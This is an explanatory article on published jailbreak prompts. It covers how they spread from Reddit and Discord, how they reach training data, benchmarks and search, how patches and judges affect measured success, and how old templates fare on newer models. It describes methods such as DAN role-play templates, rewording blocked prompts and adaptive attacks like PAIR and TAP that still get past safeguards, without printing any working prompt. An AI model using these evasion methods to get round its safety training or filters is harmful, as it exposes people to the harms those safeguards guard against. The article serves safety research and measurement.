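# Published jailbreak prompts: whether they are patched and whether they enter training data

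## What a published jailbreak is and how it can reach a later model

A jailbreak prompt is text written to make an AI model answer a request that its developer trained it to refuse. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude refuse requests for help with crimes or malware, and since ChatGPT's release in November 2022 some users have looked for wordings that get an answer anyway. Many publish what they find. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 1,405 such prompts over about a year, most of them from Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites. Publishing a jailbreak can make it stop working sooner, since developers can read the same forums. The same prompt can also end up in training data and teach later models something bad.

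*Jailbroken* (2023), an early analysis of why safety training fails, defines a jailbreak as an attack that sends a modified prompt, P′, in the hope of getting an on-topic answer to P, a request the model avoids. In the prompts that circulate on forums, the modification is usually reusable. In *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, a collection of dated jailbreak attempts, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) split each malicious prompt into a "payload", which is the harmful request, and an "exploit", which is the text around it. The exploit often has a gap where the request goes. This reusable part is usually called a template, and the same template can be used to request a phishing email or malware.

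A universal jailbreak is one that works across many harmful requests, and some are more universal than others. In 2026 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, published a draft severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks. It scores each technique on how many distinct tasks it unlocks, and separately on how easily an attacker can obtain it. A technique that is already public gets the full score for ease of access.

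A variant is an altered version of a known jailbreak prompt, with changes ranging from a few typos to a full paraphrase. A tester who pastes the same prompt into ten models is running a static attack. If the tester rewrites the prompt after each refusal, based on the model's answer, the attack is adaptive. Published prompts mostly enter the research literature as static attacks because a fixed text is easy to store and rerun.

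### Why a filter changes faster than a model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers build a model in stages. They first gather an immense amount of material from across the internet and remove duplicates and some harmful content. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months. This produces a base model with broad knowledge but no particular tendency to refuse requests. Refusals come mostly from post-training, the later stage in which the model learns to follow instructions and turn down harmful requests. The developer trains it on example answers, then rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Some developers keep available dated, fixed versions of a model, called snapshots, which researchers can test again later.

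Many commercial products add a guard model, a separate classifier that screens prompts or answers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes one that first assesses the prompt by itself, then checks the answer together with the prompt, in small batches, as the main model generates it. Judging the two together helps with coded language, which can look innocent in the answer alone. When no harmful answer arrives, a chat user often cannot tell whether the main model refused or the guard model blocked the exchange.

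Guards are quick to change because they are small and have one narrow job. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) used a guard with 137 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), compared with 8 billion for a standard one, and updated only a small subset of those parameters when new jailbreaks appeared. A guard outputs a single label, safe or unsafe, so there is comparatively little to retest. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), creating a new classifier takes 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it takes another hour or two, though deployment is sometimes delayed by days. Retraining a frontier model is slower and more expensive, and a change made to stop one attack could alter the model's behaviour elsewhere. Piet and colleagues estimate that the safety training of deployed models often lags the newest jailbreaks by months or more, whereas they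 could retrain their own detector every week.

A developer can also fix an existing model by giving it more post-training, without repeating pretraining or waiting for the next generation. A patch is any change a developer makes to a model, or to a filter around it, to stop a known attack.

### Five routes out of a forum post

Suppose a user posts a new template on a public forum in January, along with a transcript of a chatbot complying with it. Some users reply that it worked for them, and others that it did not.

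A developer's safety team might copy the template, fill the gap with a range of harmful requests, write a refusal for each, and add the results to the post-training data. The next model should then refuse that text more often, and may also refuse close variants or harmless questions placed in the same template. Developers do train this way. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the safety data in Tülu 3, an openly published post-training recipe, includes jailbreaks collected in the wild.

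The team might instead train the guard model on the template. Anthropic pays outside firms to watch public forums for jailbreaks, and it can have a language model write variations on a reported prompt so that the guard trains on more than the original wording. A guard update can protect every model behind the guard, including old ones, but it doesn't change the models themselves. If a later product runs the same model without the guard, the January template may work again. A downloadable model on someone's own computer has no guard unless that person installs one.

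The thread can reach a pretraining corpus without anyone choosing to include it. A crawler, a program that copies web pages in bulk, picks up the page, and unless the cleaning steps remove it, the template becomes a tiny part of a future model's training data. The delay is long because collection, pretraining and post-training all come before release. Outsiders can rarely check whether it happened, because few developers disclose their training data in any detail. The effect on the later model is also the hardest of the five to predict, because of the replies under the post.

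Web search can expose a model to a published jailbreak much faster than training can. A model that can search may retrieve the thread the day after it appears, even if the model's training ended a year earlier. Retrieving the text doesn't change the model's parameters, so the text stays available only for that conversation, but any later model with search can also retrieve it for as long as the page stays up. The best measurements of this mechanism come from medical exam questions, which are very different from jailbreaks. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, found that Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 sampled questions from one public test. This shows that published test material can reach a model during use, but not what a model does with a jailbreak it finds this way.

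Finally, a researcher might put the template into a benchmark, a standard test set that others run on their own models. Anyone who runs that benchmark on a later model then tests it with the January template. HarmBench, a widely used benchmark, includes prompts that combine human-written jailbreak templates with harmful requests. Chang and colleagues used 1,212 of these prompts, built from 91 templates and 300 requests. Benchmark files are also public, so they can end up in training data. A model is contaminated if its training data included test items or close copies of them, and it can then score well on the old prompts without being any harder to attack with new ones. When Chang and colleagues assembled their test set, they found some benchmark prompts in the Tülu 3 data they were about to train on, and they removed the overlap.

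Text can also pass from one route to another. For example, a crawler can copy a code repository that contains a benchmark, and a search engine can index both the repository and the copy. Wang and colleagues describe medical exam questions spreading this way across forums, exam-preparation sites and repositories, until an agent could retrieve the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions in one older benchmark.

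### The answer that comes with the prompt

When a jailbreak prompt appears in post-training data, its effect depends on the response that follows it. A refusal pushes the model towards refusing, while a compliant answer pushes it towards complying. Finding the prompt in a dataset therefore does not show which behaviour the model would learn from it.

Pretraining is messier because the model learns to predict whatever text is on the page. A transcript of a successful jailbreak shows the model a harmful request followed by a harmful answer, while a transcript of a failed attempt shows it a refusal. A news article about jailbreaks, or a forum reply complaining that the trick no longer works, instead gives the model facts about the attack, which might help it identify one or might help it describe one to somebody who asks. The January thread contains some of each.

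Real collections are just as mixed. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) merged several public chat datasets into 2.2 million conversations. It counted a conversation as a successful jailbreak if an automatic toxicity score was high for both the user's side and the model's, and as a failed one if only the user's side scored high. Most conversations were not jailbreak attempts. The rule is crude, since it counts a user who merely swears at the chatbot as a failed attacker and could miss a politely worded recipe for something dangerous. The paper is therefore better evidence that all these kinds of transcript are public than of their exact proportions.

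### Counting successes

Attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that a judge decides produced a harmful answer. The judge may be a person, a program that looks for certain phrases, or another language model. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) show in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that studies use the term for quite different quantities. Some studies take one answer per harmful request and report how often it is harmful. Others take many answers per request and count the request as a success if any answer is harmful.

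The gap between the two is large. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^K$$

If a jailbreak has a 1% chance of working per attempt, 100 attempts all fail with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%, so at least one succeeds about 63% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published comparison in which a method with a reported success rate of 89% had 392 answers per request, while the other method, at 31%, had one. With 392 attempts, even a 1% chance per attempt gives a 98% chance of at least one success.

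An average success rate can hide how much a template's success varies between requests. Suppose a template succeeds on 1% of attempts across 100 harmful requests. If every request has a 1% chance, an attacker who tries each one 100 times should get answers to about 63 of them. If the template always works on one request and never on the other 99, the average is still 1%, but the attacker only gets an answer to that one request, however many times they try the others.

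Judges also make mistakes, and their error rates differ between systems. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that each yield harmful answers half the time, with a judge that is right on 80% of the outputs of each. On one system, the judge flags 90% of the real successes and 30% of the failures, so the expected measured success rate is 60%. On the other, it flags 76% and 16%, so the expected rate is 46%. A drop of that size between an old model and a new one could come entirely from the judge.

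The right count depends on the attacker. *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (2025) argues for running each attack many times and treating its success rate as a property of that attack, because attackers have limited time and money. An attack that works half the time is more useful to them than one that works once in 400 attempts.

### Three claims about an old prompt

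People who paste last year's jailbreak into a chatbot and get a refusal often say that the developer has patched it. They are conflating three claims: that the exact prompt stopped working, that the developer patched it, and that its variants stopped working too.

To show that the exact prompt stopped working, a tester needs to run the same text, including the same harmful requests, on dated model snapshots from before and after the suspected fix, with the same settings and judge. The tester also needs to run the requests without the template, because the newer model may have become stricter or looser about the requests themselves. A prompt that still works 1% of the time has about an 82% chance of failing 20 times in a row, so the tester needs roughly 300 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once.

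A falling success rate doesn't show that the developer patched the prompt, because jailbreaks can also become less effective without anyone targeting them. Chang and colleagues compared pairs of small models that had the same data recipe and safety training but different random seeds in pretraining. The template that worked best on one model was also the best on the other in only 27% of pairs. The best evidence of a patch is a record of the change, either a statement from the developer or training data that contains the prompt. The model's behaviour can also give a hint. Shen and colleagues put a harmless sum into old templates to see whether the model would refuse it, which would suggest that something was reacting to the template rather than the request.

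The claim about variants is the broadest, and no test can fully establish it, because there are endless ways to reword a prompt. A single working variant refutes it. The strength of the evidence for it depends on how many paraphrases the tester tried and whether an adaptive attacker with a stated time budget also failed. Anthropic worded a related claim carefully in 2026, reporting that no tester had yet found a universal jailbreak for its model Claude Fable 5 but that someone probably would eventually.

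A patch can also make the exact prompt it targets work less often without stopping it completely. If a developer's change cuts a template's success rate from 60% to 1% per attempt, most people who try it once will conclude that it no longer works. But someone who sends it 100 times will still have about a 63% chance of getting at least one answer, if the attempts are independent.

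## Old jailbreak prompts retested on newer models

In 2023 OpenAI offered outside developers three dated snapshots of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, so researchers could test the same jailbreak prompts on successive versions of one model. Shen and colleagues found that popular prompts worked about as well on the June snapshot as on the March one, but mostly failed on the November one. Later studies test much newer models from more developers, but most generate new attacks for each model instead of reusing old prompts. They are better evidence about variants and new attacks than about the original prompts.

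### How jailbreak prompts spread in 2023

Shen and colleagues picked their 1,405 jailbreak prompts from 15,140 prompts of all kinds, mostly by relying on users' own tags. The full set dated from December 2022 to December 2023 and came from 14 sources, including three Reddit forums and six Discord servers. Three people independently relabelled a sample of 400 prompts and agreed with one another almost perfectly, so there seems to be little dispute about what a jailbreak prompt looks like.

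Of the 803 accounts that posted a jailbreak prompt, 632 posted only one, and commenters often debated whether it worked. But 28 accounts kept refining and reposting prompts for more than 100 days. The most active account posted 36 prompts on three Discord servers over 250 days, and quickly moved from GPT-3.5 to newer models such as GPT-4 and Google's Bard.

Shen and colleagues sorted the prompts into 131 groups by how similar their text was. About nine in ten groups had fewer than nine prompts, and these groups typically came from two accounts and lasted 42 days. The 11 larger groups lasted 208 days on average and reached seven of the 14 sources. The researchers think people copy and modify a prompt once others report that it works, while the rest soon disappear. A developer looking for a popular template would therefore tend to find many variants of it.

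The earliest large group of jailbreak prompts grew out of DAN ("do anything now"), a role-play prompt that first appeared on Reddit on 8 January 2023. Variants reached other forums about a month later. Jailbreak prompts generally started on Reddit or Discord and took 23 days on average to reach prompt-sharing websites. From September 2023, however, those websites supplied about three quarters of the prompts or more. Prompts grew longer over the year, and their length peaked in the months when OpenAI released updated models. Users may have been adding text to get around the updates, but longer prompts did not work noticeably better.

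One group of prompts took 109 days to get from Discord to the websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. In the Discord comments, Shen and colleagues found users explicitly asking others not to post the prompts on public platforms, to avoid detection. These users evidently believed that publicity makes a jailbreak stop working sooner, and the snapshot tests give some evidence on whether they were right.

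### Three snapshots of GPT-3.5

Shen and colleagues had GPT-4 draft 30 questions in each of 13 areas that OpenAI's usage policy restricted, and checked the questions by hand. They chose five jailbreak prompts from each of the 11 large groups, paired each of the 55 with every question, and ran each pair five times, for a total of 107,250 attempts. They also tested 129 prompts from the smaller groups, and asked the questions without a jailbreak prompt as a baseline.

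| GPT-3.5 snapshot | Question alone | Large groups, average | Large groups, best prompt | Small groups, average | Small groups, best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% | 64.4% | 100% |
| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% | 61.4% | 100% |
| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% | 16.2% | 86.7% |

The baseline is high because the restricted areas included political campaigning, legal opinions and financial advice, which GPT-3.5 usually discussed without a jailbreak prompt. It answered far fewer questions about crime. The March snapshot answered 0.7% of plain questions about fraud, and the jailbreak prompts raised that to 63.2%.

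By June, DAN had been public for five months and some of its variants for nearly as long, yet average success had barely changed. Publicity didn't get these prompts blocked quickly, at least in the snapshots. Average success fell much more in November, when about 71% of the prompts from the large groups worked less than 10% of the time.

Plain questions got slightly more answers than before, so OpenAI hadn't simply made the model stricter about the questions themselves. Something was apparently reacting to the jailbreak prompts. By November, a user was about four times as likely to get an answer by asking plainly as by using one of these famous prompts.

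When Shen and colleagues put the harmless question "what is the result of 1 + 1" inside the prompts that had stopped working, the November snapshot refused to answer. This is good evidence that the model, or a filter around it, was blocking the template's wording. The researchers suspected that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard, and OpenAI hadn't described any such change. They sent their findings to OpenAI and four other organisations, but only LMSYS, the group behind the Vicuna model, had replied by the time they submitted the paper.

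The block was much less effective against reworded prompts. Rewording raised the average success rate on the November snapshot from 10.3% to as much as 38.8%, and the best prompt's rate from 47.7% to as much as 85.7%. It usually took fewer than ten rewordings to find one that beat the original. Even 38.8% is slightly below the success rate for plain questions, so rewording a typical prompt mostly removed the disadvantage of using a known template. But an attacker needs only one prompt that works, and the best reworded prompt did far better than asking plainly.

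Three prompts from the smaller groups also still worked more than 80% of the time in November without any rewording, and two of them came from Discord. Half of the strongest small-group prompts on the March snapshot had also come from Discord, so two out of three is about what one would expect even if it made no difference that Discord users kept their prompts quiet.

The timing of the DAN group doesn't quite match the November patch either. Its last prompt dates from 11 October 2023, almost four weeks before the November snapshot. Shen and colleagues suggest that people stopped sharing these prompts because OpenAI kept patching them. If so, the ChatGPT website must have changed before the snapshots did, which is possible because OpenAI could add filters to the website without changing the snapshots. Users may also have switched to prompts that worked better.

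OpenAI's change did not protect other developers' models. People had written most of these prompts for ChatGPT, but the most effective of them succeeded 91% of the time on Google's PaLM 2 and 94% to 97% of the time on three openly available models.

### Two more retests of GPT-3.5

Takemoto (2024) ran a similar comparison in *All in How You Ask for It*, using the same three snapshots, the same 390 questions and handwritten prompts from Shen and colleagues' collection. The handwritten prompts' success rate fell from 77.2% on the March snapshot to 66.1% on June's and 51.3% on November's. Prompts that a program generated anew for each snapshot succeeded more than 80% of the time on all three.

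Much of the gap between the November figure of 51.3% and Shen and colleagues' 10.3% comes from a difference in how they count successes. Takemoto tried 24 handwritten prompts on each question and counted a success if any of them worked. If each prompt had an independent 10.3% chance of working, at least one would work on about 93% of questions.

The actual figure was much lower, partly because the successes were concentrated on easy questions. In November the handwritten prompts got answers to every question about political lobbying and legal opinions, but GPT-3.5 would have answered most of those without a jailbreak. Even with 24 tries, they worked on only 6.7% of the fraud questions and 10% of those about illegal activity. The newly generated prompts worked on 66.7% and 60%. For seriously harmful requests, the old prompts had therefore mostly stopped working by November 2023, but someone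 willing to generate new ones could still get answers to most questions.

Both methods got a similar number of tries, with 24 handwritten prompts and at most 25 generated ones. But the generated prompts had the advantage of being adaptive, because the program kept trying until it found one that worked on the snapshot being tested. They might also have done well on a November snapshot that had not been trained on the handwritten prompts. Takemoto's result shows that OpenAI's changes didn't stop new attacks, but it is weaker evidence about how far the block on old prompts extended to their close variants.

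The two studies also disagree on the baseline. Shen and colleagues got answers to their plain questions on 41.6% of attempts with the November snapshot. Takemoto asked each question up to 25 times and counted it as answered if any attempt succeeded, yet got answers to only 34.4% of questions. Extra attempts cannot lower the expected rate, so Takemoto's judge was most likely stricter about what counted as an answer. The direction of the trend within each paper is more reliable than any comparison of percentages between them.

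The third retest, *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2024; later published as *JailbreakRadar*), covered the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models that ordinary software developers were using. It tested them every two weeks with attacks that included the three templates with the most votes on JailbreakChat, a website that had stopped updating after May 2023. On 16 February 2024, success rates fell for every attack except one, and the JailbreakChat templates became largely ineffective. Three automated methods that use feedback to generate prompts remained relatively effective.

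That day, OpenAI redirected the general name "gpt-3.5-turbo" from the June 2023 snapshot to one from January 2024. The November snapshot, which already resisted many old prompts, had been available for three months. But anyone using the general name could have seen a jailbreak stop working overnight, and might reasonably have concluded that OpenAI had just patched it. A prompt can stop working for users long after the change responsible was made.

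The redirection also affected ordinary language tasks, which *Robustness Over Time* (Liu, Cong and colleagues, 2026) tested weekly over the same period. Between 12 and 19 February, GPT-3.5 became less accurate on three of the five tasks and more accurate on another. The sudden drop in jailbreaks therefore coincided with a new version of the model, and outsiders couldn't tell whether the drop came from a deliberate patch or from OpenAI's other changes. GPT-4's general name pointed to the same snapshot throughout the tests, and Chu and colleagues saw only minor declines in jailbreaks on that model.

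These three retests are more consistent than their percentages suggest, but they all concern GPT-3.5, so they measure only one developer's changes over about a year.

### Whether newer versions resist better

Chu and colleagues also tested Meta's Llama models, which allows a rough comparison across generations. The most popular JailbreakChat template worked on 13% of questions with Llama 2 and on essentially none with Llama 3 or Llama 3.1. The success rates of the other two templates fell from 14% and 20% to nearly zero. Plain questions got answers 31% of the time from Llama 2 and 39% of the time from both later models. As with GPT-3.5, adding an old template to a question made the later models less likely to answer it.

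The success rates of adaptive attacks fell much less over the same three generations. PAIR, in which one language model repeatedly revises a prompt based on the target's answers, went from 48% to 46% to 41%. TAP, a related method that explores several lines of revision at once, stayed between 43% and 47%. The old templates may have lost more ground because Meta trained the later models on them, or because the models learned to refuse that style of prompt more generally.

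Liu and colleagues tested more versions and found less progress. They used PAIR, TAP and a third method that alters human-written templates on several snapshots each of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, along with successive Llama models and Alibaba's Qwen models. The November 2023 snapshot of GPT-3.5 resisted jailbreaks best, and the January 2024 snapshot resisted them less well. The January 2024 version of GPT-4 did best against all three methods, but the April version that replaced it did worst against one of them. GPT-4o generally improved, which the researchers attribute to the attention that jailbreaks received in 2024.

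In Liu and colleagues' tests, how well Llama models resisted jailbreaks depended on both the model's size and the attack. At the smallest size, Llama 2 resisted all three methods best, and one version of Llama 3 was the weakest against two of them. Larger Llama 2 and Llama 3 models were generally easier to jailbreak than smaller ones. Liu and colleagues conclude that upgrades to both Llama and Qwen often failed to improve robustness, a conclusion that covers other misleading inputs as well as jailbreaks.

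The JailbreakChat templates remained largely ineffective on the January 2024 snapshot of GPT-3.5, even though Liu and colleagues found that snapshot more vulnerable than the November one to newly generated attacks. The comparison is loose because the studies used different attacks, but the results are consistent with the developer continuing to block familiar wording while the model's general resistance rises and falls.

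The November snapshot also did unusually badly on a simple test of whether a sentence is positive or negative, scoring 18.9% compared with 87.4% and 74.2% for the other two versions. Liu and colleagues found that it often didn't follow the required answer format, and they suggest that new safety systems might have harmed its performance on ordinary tasks. Their evidence for the safety systems is an OpenAI post introducing "GPTs", custom versions of ChatGPT that users can build. That post may have little to do with the snapshot, so the proposed trade-off between safety and usefulness is only a guess.

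Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) were more optimistic in *JailMeter*, finding that published jailbreaks succeeded less often overall on newer models. They applied 11 methods to 60 malicious questions and tested 12 models, four from the Llama series and eight from the GPT series. The decline was clearest within a single family. They credit better safety training, but their tests did not examine the training directly.

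A jailbreak sometimes fails on a weaker model only because the model cannot follow its instructions and produces something incoherent or off-topic. A more capable model can follow them, so an old prompt could become more effective on a newer model if safety training stayed the same. Chu and colleagues found that several attacks that disguised the request worked on GPT-4 but hardly ever on small open models, which apparently couldn't interpret the disguised requests. The decline in success on newer models therefore suggests that safety training improved enough to offset the gain in ability.

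The two 2026 studies can both be right. Jailbreak success may fall over several model generations even if some individual updates raise it. Resistance can also change by accident, since chance differences between training runs affect which prompts work. The studies also used different measures. Liu and colleagues reported how often models rejected an attack, while Huang and colleagues checked whether the model fully answered the original malicious question. A model that stopped refusing but gave vague answers would look worse on the first measure and might look better on the second.

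### How much the judge matters

Huang and colleagues tested the judges from earlier papers on 330 answers from GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. They left out explicit refusals, since almost any judge can recognise those, and had people label the rest. The labellers judged 73 of the 330 answers to be successful jailbreaks.

The judge from Shen and colleagues' paper found none of the successful jailbreaks. Chu and colleagues' judge found 72 but also counted 233 failures as successes, so it would have reported a success rate of about 92% on these answers, compared with 22% by human judgment. Yet when Chu and colleagues tested it on 640 answers of their own, it agreed with people about 95% of the time.

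Huang and colleagues deliberately chose hard cases, which explains part of the difference. They also ran both judging methods on GPT-4o mini, whereas Chu and colleagues had used GPT-4, and they used a demanding definition of success, a complete answer to the malicious question. Their own judge, designed around that definition, scored 97%. The test shows that a judge can be accurate on one set of answers and nearly useless on another, but not that the earlier papers' results were as inaccurate as these scores.

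A lenient judge could therefore miss an improvement if a newer model often agrees to help but then gives only generalities. This matters less for Shen and colleagues' main result, because the November snapshot refused even harmless arithmetic questions, and refusals are easy for a judge to recognize.

Wrongly counted successes are a bigger worry for newly generated attacks. Huang and colleagues found that several such methods did much worse than their inventors had reported, because repeated revision had turned the harmful question into a milder one. The model answered the milder question, and the original judge counted the answer as a success. The same error could have inflated the success rate of Takemoto's generated prompts, since Takemoto acknowledges that repeated rewriting can change a question's meaning.

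### Tests of models released in 2026

FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI safeguards, reported in its *Security Stress Test* (May 2026) that a public jailbreak developed for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on the new DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Across the dangerous domains FAR.AI tested, including chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, low-skill attackers got past the model's safeguards 98% to 100% of the time. A result from one model doesn't show how often old jailbreaks keep working, but it does show that a published jailbreak isn't always fixed by the next release.

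Anthropic's models did far better against old techniques. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 on 7,826 harmful requests, and added the newer Fable 5.1 some months later. Five language models from different companies judged the answers, and an answer counted as harmful only if at least four agreed.

In the static part of the test, Franco put each request through six fixed transformations, including a DAN-style role-play. Out of 46,956 attempts on each model, 80 worked on Opus 4.8 (0.17%) and 17 on Fable 5 (0.04%). Franco pooled the results for the six transformations, but even if the DAN-style one had produced all 80 successes on Opus 4.8, it would have worked on only about 1% of requests. In March 2023, popular templates had worked on GPT-3.5 about two thirds of the time, though with easier questions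 and a different judge.

Adaptive attacks were much more successful. TAP got harmful answers to 8.5% of requests to Opus 4.8 and 5.0% of requests to Fable 5. Together, TAP and PAIR produced 76% of successful jailbreaks on Opus 4.8 and 92% on Fable 5, though they made up about a fifth of the attempts. Most successes came within the first one or two revisions.

Fable 5.1, the newest of the three models, was the least robust. Franco ran only two kinds of attack on it, TAP and a one-shot persuasive rewording of the request. The combined success rate for those two attacks was 5.8% on Opus 4.8, 2.7% on Fable 5 and 8.2% on Fable 5.1. Most of the increase from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 came from the persuasive rewording, whose success rate rose from 0.4% to 7.6%. However, TAP's success rate on child-safety requests fell by nearly half.

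Franco tested Fable 5.1 with a different attacking model, which may have been better, and hadn't rerun Fable 5 with that model. Franco therefore considers the direction of the change between the two versions defensible but its exact size uncertain. The order of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 also depends on how many of the judges' five votes are required, since Opus 4.8 comes out worse if one or two are enough.

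Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 on TAP also comes largely from empty responses. Fable 5 returned one for 44% of the prompts in the two shared tests, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8. Among the prompts that got a response, TAP succeeded about 10% of the time on both models. An empty response is a good outcome for a developer trying to prevent harm, but outsiders can't tell from it whether the model had become harder to manipulate or something around the model had stopped the exchange. The tests also used an API, without the full set of filters and monitoring that a commercial product might have.

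FAR.AI compared developers more directly in July. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it tested four models under identical conditions and estimated what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak each one reliably for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Its tool starts from a range of problematic prompts and generates more than a thousand versions, so this is a test of variants and not of a few fixed texts. The results by developer were:

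| Developer | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | Held |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | Held |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Broke for under $300 |
| SpaceXAI | Grok 4.5 | Broke for under $300 |

All four were leading models at the time, so the difference probably reflects each company's investment in safeguards more than its model's age. "Held" only means that this tool didn't find a reliable jailbreak. Franco did get some harmful answers from Fable 5, but tested a much wider range of requests and counted isolated successes. A filter that concentrates on weapons and cyberattacks could do well in FAR.AI's test and still let through many of the answers Franco counted. Developers can also make a filter cover wording they haven't seen, and in some experiments a few examples of an attack were enough.

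The tests with the most models come from the security company Gray Swan, whose *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has results for 54 models on attacks seeking help with chemical or biological weapons. Gray Swan gets the attacks from public competitions in which people try to break AI systems. In November 2026, a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons had a 1.4% chance of success on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance on Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Gray Swan keeps the test items private to avoid contamination, so outsiders cannot check how many of the attacks were already circulating when each model came out.

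## Why an old prompt can stop working without being patched

When a developer trains a new model from scratch, some jailbreaks that worked on the old model get weaker and others get stronger, even if nobody tried to block any of them. Chang and colleagues measured this by training many small models that differ only by chance. Published prompts also tend to work less well on later models because people publish the ones that did unusually well on an earlier model. A change in how researchers count successes can also look like a change in the model.

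### Training the same model again

Chang and colleagues took 75 language models, each with a billion parameters, from a public collection called DataDecide. The models came in 25 sets of three, and each set had its own recipe for choosing and filtering training text. Models within a set differed only in their random seed, a number that fixes a model's starting parameters and the order in which it reads the training text. The researchers put every model through the same safety post-training twice, changing only the order of the examples, which produced 150 models.

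They then sent each model 3,212 jailbreak prompts, 20 times each, and used the WildGuard classifier to label every answer as a refusal or not. Each model's profile lists how often each prompt got past it. A correlation of 1 between two profiles would mean that the prompts that work best on one model also work best on the other. The correlations below are corrected for the noise from having only 20 answers per prompt.

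| What differs between the two models | Correlation of profiles | Success of one model's strongest prompts on the other, relative to the first | Chance that a prompt working at least 90% of the time on one also does so on the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training seed only | 0.984 | 99% | 75% |
| Pretraining run | 0.811 | 93% | 61% |
| Pretraining run and data | 0.779 | 92% | 59% |

Changing the pretraining run alone produces most of the difference between models in which jailbreaks work, and changing the data as well adds little. Chang and colleagues had predicted that the data would matter at least as much as the run. The data explained about half of the variation between models in how often jailbreaks worked overall, but it had little influence on which ones worked.

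Reusing the seed doesn't preserve a model's weaknesses either. The researchers repeated one pretraining run twice from its original seed, and the resulting models correlated with the original and with each other at only 0.844. Graphics chips don't do their arithmetic exactly the same way every time, and the tiny differences grow during training.

WildGuard labelled 53% of these answers as something other than a refusal, but a check against human labels lowered that figure to about 28%. These mistakes don't seem to have created the main result. Two of the researchers labelled 1,200 answers from four of the models by hand, and models that shared a pretraining run still agreed more closely than models that didn't.

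### Losing first place is not the same as failing

Of the 91 templates, the best on one model was also the best on a model from a different pretraining run in only 27% of pairs, compared with 67% when only the post-training seed changed. Even when one template beat another by 10 to 20 percentage points on one model, the order flipped 25% of the time on a model from a different pretraining run, compared with 2% when only the post-training seed changed.

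A forum's favourite jailbreak will often lose its top spot on a new model for no particular reason, but it will usually still work. Chang and colleagues took the most effective tenth of prompts for each model and tried them on a model from another training run on the same data, where they succeeded about 93% as often.

The published figures imply that a prompt that worked at least 90% of the time on one model had only about a 1 in 200 chance of working 10% of the time or less on a model from another training run on the same data. When the data also differed, the chance was about 1 in 110. So if a famous prompt goes from nearly always working to almost never working, that is a change a new training run alone seldom produces, at least in these models.

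### Why published prompts tend to do worse later

People mostly post jailbreak prompts that worked on some model. Part of the reason they worked is specific to that model and doesn't apply to the next one, so their average success rate should fall, an effect known as regression to the mean.

The correlation gives a rough size for the effect. If the relation between two runs is linear and success rates are equally spread out in both, a prompt that is 2 standard deviations above average on one run should be about 2 × 0.811, or 1.6, standard deviations above average on the other. Suppose that on both models the average prompt works 40% of the time and the standard deviation is 15 percentage points. If the best prompt on the first model works 70% of the time, it should work about 64% of the time on the second. A different prompt may replace it as the best and work 70% of the time on the second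 model.

The linear rule is only approximate, because success rates can't go above 100%, but it does reasonably well on Chang and colleagues' main data recipe. The average success rate there was 49%, and the rule predicts that a prompt that always worked on one model would work about 90% of the time on another run. The measured rate for the strongest prompts was 93%.

A prompt can also seem to stop working because its original success was partly luck. If 1,000 people each try a different new prompt once, and each prompt works 5% of the time, about 50 people will succeed and post their prompts. Anyone who then tries those 50 prompts once each on the same model should expect only two or three successes. It would look as though the developer had blocked nearly all of them.

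Chang and colleagues kept this kind of luck out of the 93% figure by using half of each model's answers to choose its strongest prompts and the other half to measure how well those prompts worked. Luck can still mislead forum users and anyone who retests an old prompt by pasting it in once. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) compared single tests of whether a model refuses with the result of repeated tests. At a temperature of 1.0, which makes a model choose its words fairly randomly, the single test was wrong about one time in ten.

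A published prompt should lose more effectiveness on the next model the harder its author searched for it. A program that tries thousands of wordings against one model will find prompts that closely fit that model's quirks, so these should lose more than a simple role-play that hundreds of users have confirmed. In both cases, selection would explain a modest average decline, but not why a strong prompt would stop working altogether.

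### New safety data can weaken many prompts at once

In all the comparisons so far, the models had the same safety training. Chang and colleagues also replaced the about 111,000 safety examples in the first stage of post-training with the same number from other public collections. They kept the number of refusals of harmful prompts the same and didn't choose the new examples to stop any particular jailbreak in their test.

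After the safety data changed, average jailbreak success on the main data recipe fell from 49% to 25%, by WildGuard's labels, although the researchers had expected it to rise. The change also altered which prompts worked best more than a new pretraining run did. The prompts' success rates correlated at only 0.558 between two models built on the same pretraining run but with different safety data.

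Nearly all of the extra reshuffling was among prompts from WildJailbreak, a dataset whose training examples were part of the original safety data. The handwritten templates, which are more like the ones people share on forums, mostly kept their order of effectiveness, with a correlation of 0.821. The correlation doesn't measure how much less effective they became as a group, because it ignores changes that affect every prompt equally.

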